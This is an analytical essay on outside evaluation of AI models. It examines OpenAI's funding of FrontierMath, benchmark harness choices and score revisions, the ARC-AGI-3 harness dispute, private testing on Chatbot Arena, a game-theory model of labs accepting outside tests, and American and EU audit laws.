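Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said Epoch should have pushed harder for transparency, particularly towards the mathematicians (as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material. OpenAI has said it did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders cannot check them.

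The 50 problems with hidden solutions were supposed to provide that check, but Epoch AI was still preparing them after OpenAI had announced o3's results. OpenAI was also going to receive the questions without the solutions, and a company with strong mathematicians and models can work out some of the answers.

Fifty problems are also too few to detect anything but a large discrepancy. OpenAI claimed a score of about 25% for o3. If a model's true score is 25%, the standard error is about 6.1 percentage points on the 50 hidden problems and 2.7 on the other 250, and the standard error of the difference is √(6.1² + 2.7²), or about 6.7. The model would have to score about 13 points lower on the hidden set before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a modest unfair advantage would go unnoticed.

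The benchmark grew to include 50 harder problems, known as Tier 4, as part of an expansion that OpenAI had commissioned. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version a month later. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, so 147 of the original 350 (42%) were flawed. The new version has 338 problems, only 12 of them public.

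OpenAI could read most of the solutions throughout, but a funder's access evidently does not guarantee that anyone checks the answers. Other outsiders could not check them because the problems were private. Epoch AI deserves credit for publishing a figure that reflected badly on its own work and on a benchmark OpenAI had paid for.

The errors could help detect misuse. A model that had memorised the solutions would tend to repeat the wrong official answers. Epoch AI could check whether OpenAI's older models gave the original wrong answers to the corrected problems more often than comparable rival models did. The comparison matters because a model might make the same mistake as the problem's author without having seen the solution.

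Epoch AI also promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked. The page for the corrected version says near the top that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. This disclosure solves the problem of secrecy but leaves rivals at a disadvantage. OpenAI can run the problems in-house as often as it likes, while Anthropic or Google has to rely on Epoch AI to test its models on them.

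### What a laboratory can influence

Critics of early involvement worry that a laboratory will shape the test to suit itself, see it early, or discourage results it doesn't want. All three can happen even when the laboratory acts in good faith, which makes them harder to prevent.

Esposito and Zhang describe the incentive to shape a test with a simple model. A benchmark gives each task a weight, and a company can try to change it:

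new weight = original weight + λ × effort × advantage

"Effort" is how hard the company pushes, and "advantage" shows whether the task suits its models. λ measures how open the builders are to influence, so lobbying has no effect when λ is zero. The company weighs the reward for a better score against the effort required, so it has more reason to push when λ is large or when the score affects its sales, reputation or treatment by regulators. Companies may put little pressure on an obscure draft, but once a benchmark succeeds, they have more to gain from shaping the next version in their favor.

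Changing the mix of tasks in a benchmark has the same effect as openly changing how its scores are weighted. Suppose model A solves 80% of coding tasks and 50% of legal tasks, while model B solves 60% and 75%. On a benchmark with 50 tasks of each kind, B wins by 67.5% to 65%. If A's developer persuades the benchmark's builder to use 60 coding tasks and 40 legal ones, A wins by 68% to 66%. Every task is still fair, and the developer may sincerely believe that coding matters more.

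Esposito and Zhang add that whoever controls a benchmark can choose when to retire tasks that have become too easy or inconvenient. They model the incentives but have no data on how often companies act on them. Neither OpenAI case shows that the company chose a task to favor its own models.

Seeing a test early can raise a laboratory's score even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems. A laboratory might run 20 versions of a model on 250 problems and release the one that scores highest. If each version has a true success rate of 25%, chance alone gives each score a standard error of 2.7 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above the true rate. The released version will therefore score about 30% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real versions of a model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so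 the effect would usually be smaller.

The last danger is hard to observe because it may leave no evidence. A laboratory that cares mainly about revenue might prefer a weak safety benchmark, or none, to a good one that obliged it to spend money on improvements. Its staff need only say, sometimes correctly, that the subject is immature or that the test costs too much, and a builder who wants their support may quietly drop the test.

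FrontierMath is a documented example of a funder controlling information, because OpenAI could decide when Epoch AI named it as the funder. But under the contract, Epoch AI could publish any model's score, including a bad one for OpenAI. There is no public evidence that OpenAI suppressed a result in either case.

### Ways to protect independence

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and there is little excuse for omitting it. It has to come before contributors start work and before the first scores appear, and it has to cover ownership and access as well as funding. When Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support, it disclosed the funding but not the ownership and access terms, which mattered more for judging o3's score. Even with full disclosure, a laboratory can still influence the tasks, and readers may not know how much to discount the results.

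Having several funders makes it harder for any one of them to threaten the builder. A project that gets a quarter of its money from each of four sources can survive losing one. But four laboratories may all dislike the same subject, so adding a charity or a government helps more than adding another laboratory.

Builders may struggle to fund benchmarks without laboratories, though. Esposito and Zhang argue that builders can recover only part of a benchmark's value to the public, because regulators, customers and rival laboratories can all use the scores without paying. If a benchmark is worth $10 million in total to those who rely on it, but its builder can earn back only 10% of that, the builder will lose money by spending more than $1 million on it. Laboratories have money and want tests, so builders will keep turning to them for funding.

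Another option is to invite rival laboratories to design the benchmark together, as MLCommons, a consortium that includes companies, did with the safety benchmark AILuminate. Rivals are well placed to object when a task favors one of them, but they have less reason to object when the group leaves out a subject that would embarrass them all. A consortium therefore needs independent members who can insist on including such subjects.

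Withholding tasks from the funder directly addresses early access, provided that the funder can't see the questions either. A small withheld set like FrontierMath's is not enough to detect an unfair gain. To detect a gain of five points for a model that scores about 25%, a builder would need nearly 600 problems in the open set and as many in the hidden one. That is more than three times as many as FrontierMath had, and expert problems are expensive. For a benchmark of FrontierMath's size, it makes more sense to withhold every scored task and give the funder a few samples.

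Esposito and Zhang recommend a similar arrangement. They would keep the live tasks secret but publish how the builders choose tasks and test for contamination, and who checks the tasks. An organisation independent of the laboratories would be in charge. Their model assumes that exposing tasks makes a benchmark wear out faster and that open procedures help to renew it, so it can't show that either is true. FrontierMath's errors strengthen the case for adding confidential outside reviewers.

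OpenAI also concluded from its first audit that benchmarks need privately written tasks, and cited its own GDPval, whose tasks professionals write, as an example. Private tasks would reduce contamination. But if the laboratory writes and keeps them, outsiders lose more than they gain, because the test is no longer third-party for that laboratory.

A builder can also limit what the laboratory comments on. It is fairly safe to ask about file formats, running time and banned software, but not about topics, pass marks or publication. The boundary isn't perfect, since a limit on cost can rule out trials with people, and the choice of harness can change the scores. Applied strictly, it would also stop the builder from asking the most useful question, which is what decision the laboratory needs help with.

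The best compromise is probably to ask several laboratories about their needs before writing any tasks, and then to choose the subject and the scoring without them. The laboratories can later try the software on sample tasks that won't count. A written agreement should let the builder publish every result and name every funder from the start. The builder could also publish the laboratories' suggestions and note which ones it accepted. Most of these steps don't make the benchmark harder to use. If a laboratory refuses the publication terms, the builder finds out before any money changes hands.

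### Whether involvement causes adoption

Most of the advice to involve laboratories comes from people who built successful benchmarks or looked at famous ones. Wei's list consists of well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. He mentions his own failure in histopathology, but attributes it to the subject and doesn't say whether he consulted anyone.

Success stories alone can't show that involving laboratories works. Suppose 80% of benchmark builders talk to laboratories, and it makes no difference. Then about 80% of successful benchmarks will have builders who talked to a laboratory, but so will about 80% of failed ones, which are rarely written about. To learn whether involvement helps, one has to compare the successes with the failures.

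Links to the right companies are not enough to get a benchmark adopted. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies helped to found, built SafeLife, a benchmark for AI agents that learn by trial and error. It received few submissions and had little influence. This is only one case, and belonging to an organisation is not the same as trying out a draft of its benchmark, so it doesn't refute the advice to involve laboratories early.

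Another problem is that OpenAI's interest came before its involvement in both SWE-bench and FrontierMath. It got involved in SWE-bench because people were already using the benchmark, and it commissioned FrontierMath because it wanted such a test. Neither case shows whether a builder can win an indifferent laboratory's support by persuading it to comment on a draft.

A funder with many projects could test whether early meetings with laboratories increase adoption. It could pick half of its new benchmarks at random, arrange meetings with laboratories for those, and count how many from each half appear in system cards two years later. The test would need a fairly large number of benchmarks. With 20 in each half, and uptake of 50% with meetings and 25% without, the standard error of the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so the 25-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 60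 in each half, the standard error would be about 8.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

Until someone tries this, the argument for early contact is that it takes little time. A few conversations and a trial run take perhaps a few weeks, and they can reveal a banned software package or a question the laboratory has already answered. That is reason enough to have them, but a much weaker reason to give a laboratory ownership of the tasks or control over what the builder may disclose, since nobody has shown that deeper involvement wins more adoption than light consultation.

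## Commercial and reputational reasons to take part or stay out

A laboratory has little to gain from an outside benchmark unless somebody reacts to the score. Journalists and rival laboratories clearly do. Customers seem to react less than one would expect from release announcements, and there is hardly any evidence on whether investors or job applicants react.

### Who reacts to scores

When people choose AI models for their work, a low benchmark score does more to disqualify a model than a high one does to get it chosen. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) report this in *More than Marketing?*, based on interviews with 19 people in the United States who used benchmarks at work or had decided not to. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. All of them compared models by their scores. One research engineer said that a very poor result could be a "hammer blow" to a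 project, but a software developer had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

Buyers can use scores to rank models, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. One engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores 70% to 80%. A law firm can't tell from those scores whether to rely on the models now or wait until they reach 95%. If people would score only 60% on the same benchmark, the models are already doing very well. Some interviewees therefore built private tests from their own work, and others tried the models by hand.

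Hardy and colleagues compare their findings with a theory that people take up new technology when they expect it to be useful, find it easy to use, see others using it, and have the support they need. Public benchmarks did well on all of these except usefulness. One doctoral student said that researchers run tests like MMLU because "everyone uses them".

If most buyers behave this way, a laboratory may lose more from a bad score than it gains from a top score. It then has good reason to publish respectable results on the benchmarks everyone expects and to leave out any on which its model does badly.

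The study is small, though, and relied partly on referrals to find interviewees, few of whom had given up on benchmarks. Models have also changed a great deal since September 2024. More recent signs of customers' influence concern matters other than benchmarks, such as privacy. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in 2026 customers objected to a policy that let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, and the company offered them a more private arrangement.

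The evidence about investors is much thinner. Hardy and colleagues spoke to one venture capitalist, who found benchmarks a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed and compared public benchmarking to propaganda. ARC Prize's *Benchmarks Matter* claims that evaluations shape investment, research priorities and government purchasing. It offers no data, and ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs benchmarks, has an interest in the claim. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) writes that topping leaderboards can help a company win customers and hire engineers. This is plausible, but Forlini gives no figures either.

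Journalists' reactions are easier to document. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% on the harness used for Sol. The Next Web admits that it also printed the misleading comparison.

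Rivals also react to each other's results, sometimes within days. Google's Gemini took first place on Chatbot Arena on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a newer Gemini model regained first place the next day. In July 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI published a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, obtained under different conditions.

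### Why laboratories prefer to report their own scores

A laboratory that runs a benchmark itself doesn't have to show outsiders an unreleased model, wait for their results or worry about what they will publish. It also chooses the test conditions, which vary more than readers might expect.

Laboratories ran SWE-bench Verified with different tools, included different tasks and averaged different numbers of runs. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then dropped the planning tool for Claude 4. Google gave Gemini 3 a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting its answer, and averaged ten runs. OpenAI averaged four runs for o3-mini. Anthropic averaged 25 for Opus 4.6 but went back to five for Opus 4.7.

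Some of these differences are harmless, such as averaging more runs, which makes a score more precise without raising it. Extra tools or longer reasoning can raise the score, so they are a much bigger problem for anyone comparing two models.

Voting among repeated attempts can also raise a score. On the AIME mathematics problems, OpenAI used to have a model answer each problem many times and submit the most common answer. If a model gets a problem right 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, a vote among 64 attempts will almost always choose the right answer. OpenAI used 64 attempts for o1 and eight for o3. For GPT-5 it apparently dropped the vote and added tools, and it warned readers not to compare those results directly with scores obtained without tools.

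Much of this can be explained innocently. The weeks before a release are hectic, and if a few runs fail, staff may average the others rather than delay the launch. But the laboratory also knows which conditions give the best result.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra shows how much can change even after publication. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found several scores that had moved, some of them twice:

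| Test | Model | First version, 3 September | Later that day | 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's version | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

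The mathematics scores are all consistent with a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable 5.1 answered 36 correctly, then 32, then 34. A difference of two problems should barely change anyone's view of the model, but it shifts the model's score by five points on a chart comparing it with rivals.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation scores vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also thought late changes were normal, but wants companies to explain each revision. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy were more suspicious. They described "benchmaxxing", the practice of re-running tests under new conditions to get a higher score, and complained that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

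The changes are weak evidence of deliberate manipulation, because OpenAI reversed several of them and raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a medical benchmark. But a company that publishes its own results can change them without telling anyone, and readers would probably not have noticed these changes without the archived copies.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of whether an outside organisation can do better, because ARC Prize runs the scored tasks itself. The benchmark puts a model in turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many actions the model needs on each level compared with the median for people who completed that level.

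The official harness is plain so that every laboratory's model faces the same conditions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that this plainness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

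The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% on the public tasks with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Opus 5 earned its score on tasks that ARC Prize keeps hidden, and Sol had done worse on those with the official harness, scoring 7.8% compared with 13.3% on the public tasks. If the new settings left the ratio between the two scores unchanged, Sol's 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the hidden tasks, well below Opus 5. This is a rough guess, since the settings might have helped more on one set than on the other.

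OpenAI still had a fair point about the harness. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a laboratory shouldn't use a harness built for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to all its customers. He accepted that this might make comparisons between companies less even, as long as everyone reported their settings and costs.

By September, ARC Prize was testing Astra in two ways. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the laboratory's own features for managing a long conversation, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

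| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

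Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The harness mattered far more than the effort setting, and the better results also cost less.

Forlini also noticed that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the live version gave 99.99%. The table may explain this change, since the draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort and the live figure is close to its best result at any effort. OpenAI's announcement disclosed that it reported the highest score at any effort.

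The Provider Adapter score is more useful for deciding whether to build a product with Astra, because the product can use the same features. The Standard harness is better for comparing Astra with a rival until ARC Prize has tested both companies' models with their own features. Even on that harness, Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is impressive, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

OpenAI disputed the official setup when its model did badly, but when Astra did well, its launch post included praise from ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt. This need not be cynical, since people naturally look harder for faults in a test they have just failed. As a result, benchmark builders hear many more complaints about conditions that lower scores than about conditions that raise them.

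ARC Prize's rules for verified scores limit what a laboratory can do about a bad result. ARC Prize runs the hidden tasks itself and requires the laboratory to agree not to keep them. It refuses to serve as a development tool, so a laboratory can't expect to keep submitting new versions. If it tests a model before release, it publishes the result within 30 days of the release, and no sponsor can delay publication. Laboratories donate money and computing credits, but ARC Prize discloses the donations and says donors get no influence over testing. Staff and board members with a stake in a laboratory stay out of decisions about that laboratory.

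ARC Prize's rules have some weak points. It reports a single run instead of an average, so chance has more effect on each score. It caps each run on the hidden tasks at $10,000, but all twelve Astra results cost more than that, so it must have waived the cap or counted the costs differently. For its main leaderboard, it also requires commercial services to earn more than $10 million a month, which would be hard for a small developer. The theory behind this requirement is that companies with many customers are under pressure to build generally useful models.

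A laboratory can also stay out without meaning to. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data-retention policy would have exposed the hidden tasks. Anthropic had adopted the policy to detect misuse and cyberattacks. When Astra came out, Willison noted that there was still no published Fable 5 result to compare it with.

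### Whether one laboratory's acceptance would press the rest

Some advocates of outside testing argue that one willing laboratory would be enough, because it could present itself as the honest company and its rivals would then have to explain why they refused. A simple game with two laboratories, A and B, shows what has to be true for this to work.

In this example, two laboratories each accept or refuse outside testing, and invented numbers represent their commercial gain. If both refuse, they report their own scores and get 4 each. If only one accepts, it gets 1, because looking honest partly makes up for losing control of its results. The one that refuses still gets 4 from self-reporting but loses 6 in reputation, for a total of −2. If both accept, neither looks more honest than the other, and each gets 0.

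| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 1 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 1, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

An outcome is stable if neither laboratory can do better by changing its own choice. Both refusing is stable, since a laboratory that switched would drop from 4 to 1. Both accepting is also stable, since a laboratory that switched would drop from 0 to −2. The two mixed outcomes are unstable, because either laboratory would gain by copying the other.

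The advocates are right that the second laboratory, B, does better to follow once A has accepted and can't back out. But A can foresee that B will follow and that going first would therefore leave A with 0 instead of 4, so A has no commercial reason to start.

If the laboratories choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will accept with probability q, A expects to earn 1 − q by accepting and 4 − 6q by refusing, so it should accept only if q is above 60%. A vague statement of support from a rival is unlikely to make a laboratory that confident. A binding joint promise could, but the laboratories have little reason to make one because both earn more when both refuse.

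A large buyer can change this. Suppose it will buy only from laboratories that accept outside testing, and its business is worth 5 to each laboratory that does:

| | B refuses | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| **A accepts** | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Each laboratory now does better by accepting, whatever its rival does, so the only stable outcome is for both to accept. In this example, that requires the buyer's business to be worth more than 3, the difference between a laboratory's payoff when both refuse and self-report and its payoff when it alone is tested.

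The least certain number is the penalty for refusing alone. If it were 2 instead of 6, the refusing laboratory would still have 2, more than the 0 from accepting. Without the buyer, both laboratories would refuse. The interviews by Hardy and colleagues give some reason to expect a small penalty, since buyers who don't rely on public scores may not care who produced them.

The game also leaves out how well the models score. A laboratory that expects to outscore its rival might gain 5 from an outside test even if the rival takes it too. It would then volunteer without any help from a buyer, and the rival would follow unless losing the comparison hurt it more than refusing the test. This may be the most realistic way for outside testing to spread, but it works only for benchmarks on which some leading laboratory expects to look good.

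Real laboratories can also accept one test and refuse another, or change their minds with the next model. There are more than two laboratories, and a few refusals among ten companies attract less attention than one refusal between two. The game's payoffs leave out the public, though better information about a dangerous model could be worth a great deal to people who buy nothing from either company.

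### The comparison with car crash ratings

Euro NCAP, an independent programme that has rated the crash safety of new cars since 1997, is a popular example of voluntary testing that worked. Car manufacturers attacked it at first, claiming the tests were so severe that no car could earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Manufacturers now take part because good safety ratings help them sell cars.

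The story fits part of the game quite well. The manufacturers preferred to keep control of their safety claims, and their objection lost its force once a competitor had a good result to advertise, because it is hard to call a test impossible after a rival has done well on it. Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3, where OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%.

But the comparison with car safety is weakest for the dangers that make outside testing most important. People who buy a safe car are mostly protecting themselves and their passengers, while the victims of a biological weapon or a cyberattack would mostly be strangers to the customer whose AI model helped cause it. Customers may therefore pay extra for a model that writes reliable code, but not for one that is less useful to terrorists.

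A manufacturer that redesigns a car to do well in the official crash test will usually make it safer in other crashes too, whereas a laboratory can raise a benchmark score by training on similar questions, and its customers may notice no improvement.

A tester can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help. Outsiders can likewise pay to use a released model, but they need the laboratory's permission to test one before release. Cars already on the road also stay much the same after a test, whereas a laboratory can change a model or its safeguards while customers keep using it under the same name.

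Euro NCAP has made its tests harder over the years, and it tells buyers clearly that ratings from different periods are not comparable. Laboratories could easily give a similar warning about their benchmark scores whenever they change a harness or the number of runs.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Laboratories have been eager to take part in Chatbot Arena, but taking part in an outside test does not stop them from selecting their best result. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates skill from the results of paired contests. On the usual scale, and leaving ties aside:

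chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests, and one with an 11-point lead about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models under false names. The public leaderboard showed a score only for the version each company released. In the first three months of 2025, Meta tested 27 versions on the main leaderboard while preparing Llama 4, and Google tested ten. The study found no private tests by academic laboratories.

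A company that tests several versions of a model and picks the one with the best score gains partly from luck and partly from finding a better version. If the versions are all equally good, the whole gain is luck. Suppose instead that a company enters ten versions whose true scores average 1200, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest measured score will be about 1234 on average, and the true score of the version that earned it will be about 1228. New votes would remove the 6 points due to luck, but the company would keep the 28 points that came from choosing a better version.

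Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck in a real experiment. They entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that sees both scores can publish the higher one. LMArena was more persuasive about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere in the paper they gave about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena pointed out that both the simulation's spread of scores and its result depended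 on numbers the researchers had chosen. It estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in.

LMArena also argued that any lasting advantage must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. In the example above, LMArena would be defending the 28 points. This defence is reasonable if voters' preferences match what customers need and every company has the same chance to experiment. Singh and colleagues doubt both conditions. They showed in a simulation that a weaker family of models with many private entries can outrank a stronger one with a single entry.

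LMArena said that any provider could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. It added that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But a small company gains little from a rule it doesn't know how to use. Singh and colleagues say they didn't learn about the testing of multiple versions until late 2024, while asking LMArena why their own model was getting so few votes.

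Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their jobs gave them a motive to criticize the leaderboard, but also the access they needed to run the experiment.

Chatbot Arena gives companies publicity and users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. Still, a laboratory that can collect thousands of free prompts has a good reason to take part even if it never reaches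 first place.

The two sides also disagreed about what share of the site's activity involved open models. LMArena put it at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting less than 9%. Much of this disagreement was about labels, because the lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding the researchers' own figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Meta also drew criticism outside the study. The company denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's benchmark results by using an internal version instead of the one it released. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

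Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of versions that companies withdrew, and to limit private testing, perhaps to three versions at a time. LMArena (2025) did neither in the rules it updated that September. Every provider may still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. LMArena did agree to keep a public list of models retired from the contests. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it had offered to mark a score as provisional only if the company had tested more than ten versions at once. Under the September rules, however, any score that relies on votes from before the model's release counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

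The new votes correct for luck, but they don't resolve Willison's complaint, made soon after the study appeared, that a company can enter dozens of versions, release the one voters like best and keep the other scores private.

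## Laws, contracts and public commitments that require outside evaluation

Laws and contracts can limit a laboratory's freedom to refuse an outside test or keep a bad result private, while competition and publicity leave that freedom intact. By October 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring large developers to undergo outside audits, and members of Congress had introduced a stricter bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had also promised to let outsiders work inside the companies. But these rules and promises mostly specify who checks a laboratory, not which tests they use.

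### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers can do this themselves. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, also agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one they have already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a particular benchmark.

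*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys eight American laws and proposals. Most involve independent verification organisations, licensed groups of outside experts who judge whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety and risk.

Of the five measures that had become law by October 2026, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to use third parties. From 2028, large frontier developers must undergo an annual audit covering catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law doesn't assign any agency to approve them.

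Under California's SB 813, a state agency will approve verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would license outside organisations to assess very large developers and require those developers to use them. Every six months, the licensed organisations would verify that the developers were keeping catastrophic risks under control.

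| Instrument | Status in October 2026 | What developers must do | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Evaluate their most capable models | Optional |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Follow it if they sign | Required, with two exceptions |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Undergo an annual audit from 2028 | Required |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Nothing | Can apply for state approval |
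| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Nothing | Up to five can join a state pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Undergo an assessment every six months | Required |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Undergo an audit every six months | Required |

The last of these would also override some state AI laws, so the states' experiments may not survive if Congress acts.

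Kalkar and colleagues mention no benchmark that any of the eight measures would require, and no duty to publish scores. Their summaries are short, so the measures' full texts may say more about publication, but they would probably have mentioned a compulsory benchmark.

Legislators have good reasons not to name a benchmark in a statute. Illinois passed its law about a year and a half before the first audits could begin, and a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro can become obsolete in half that time. A benchmark that legislators picked in 2026 might give auditors no useful information by 2028.

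Audits may not keep pace with model releases. Leading laboratories release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a company might release six between annual audits, or three under the FRONTIER AI Act's schedule. The researchers want each finding to apply only to the version the evaluators tested, with a new review whenever the developer replaces it.

The American measures that would require developers to undergo assessment all focus on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill with an even narrower trigger, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

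Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus lets developers set the agenda and neglects more common harms. They work for organisations that could gain from a broader market for evaluation, but they are right about the likely effect. These laws would increase demand for tests of virology and hacking, which laboratories already run, but would do little for privacy or bias.

### Voluntary practice before the September pledges

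In 2024, AI Lab Watch, a blog about laboratories' safety practices, criticized the leading companies for barely using outside evaluators before releasing models. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since then. The blog found only one recent case of early access, in which Google DeepMind let outsiders, apparently including the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), test its Gemini models. Google gave them only versions with safety training and did not let them train the models further.

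Companies could reply that they had used external red-teaming, as they had promised the White House. AI Lab Watch thought this a poor substitute. In red-teaming, a few experts might each spend ten hours trying to provoke dangerous behavior, whereas an evaluation team might spend 10,000 hours developing standardised tests. These numbers are rough, but they show how a company could keep a promise of "outside testing" with little effort.

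The blog predicted that laboratories would probably not let a meaningful outside test block a release unless regulation forced them to. It also doubted that any existing test was good enough for a government to impose, but expected evaluators to build better ones if governments showed interest. The first prediction has held up so far, since none of the voluntary commitments laboratories made in 2026 lets an outside test block a release.

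Laboratories used more outside evaluators over the next two years, though on cautious terms. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that outside assessment could complement internal work but not replace it. It recommended giving assessors the minimum information they need and protecting training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But the Forum also explained in the same report that repeating a laboratory's test may require a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, so a company that provides only the minimum may leave an assessor unable to check its results.

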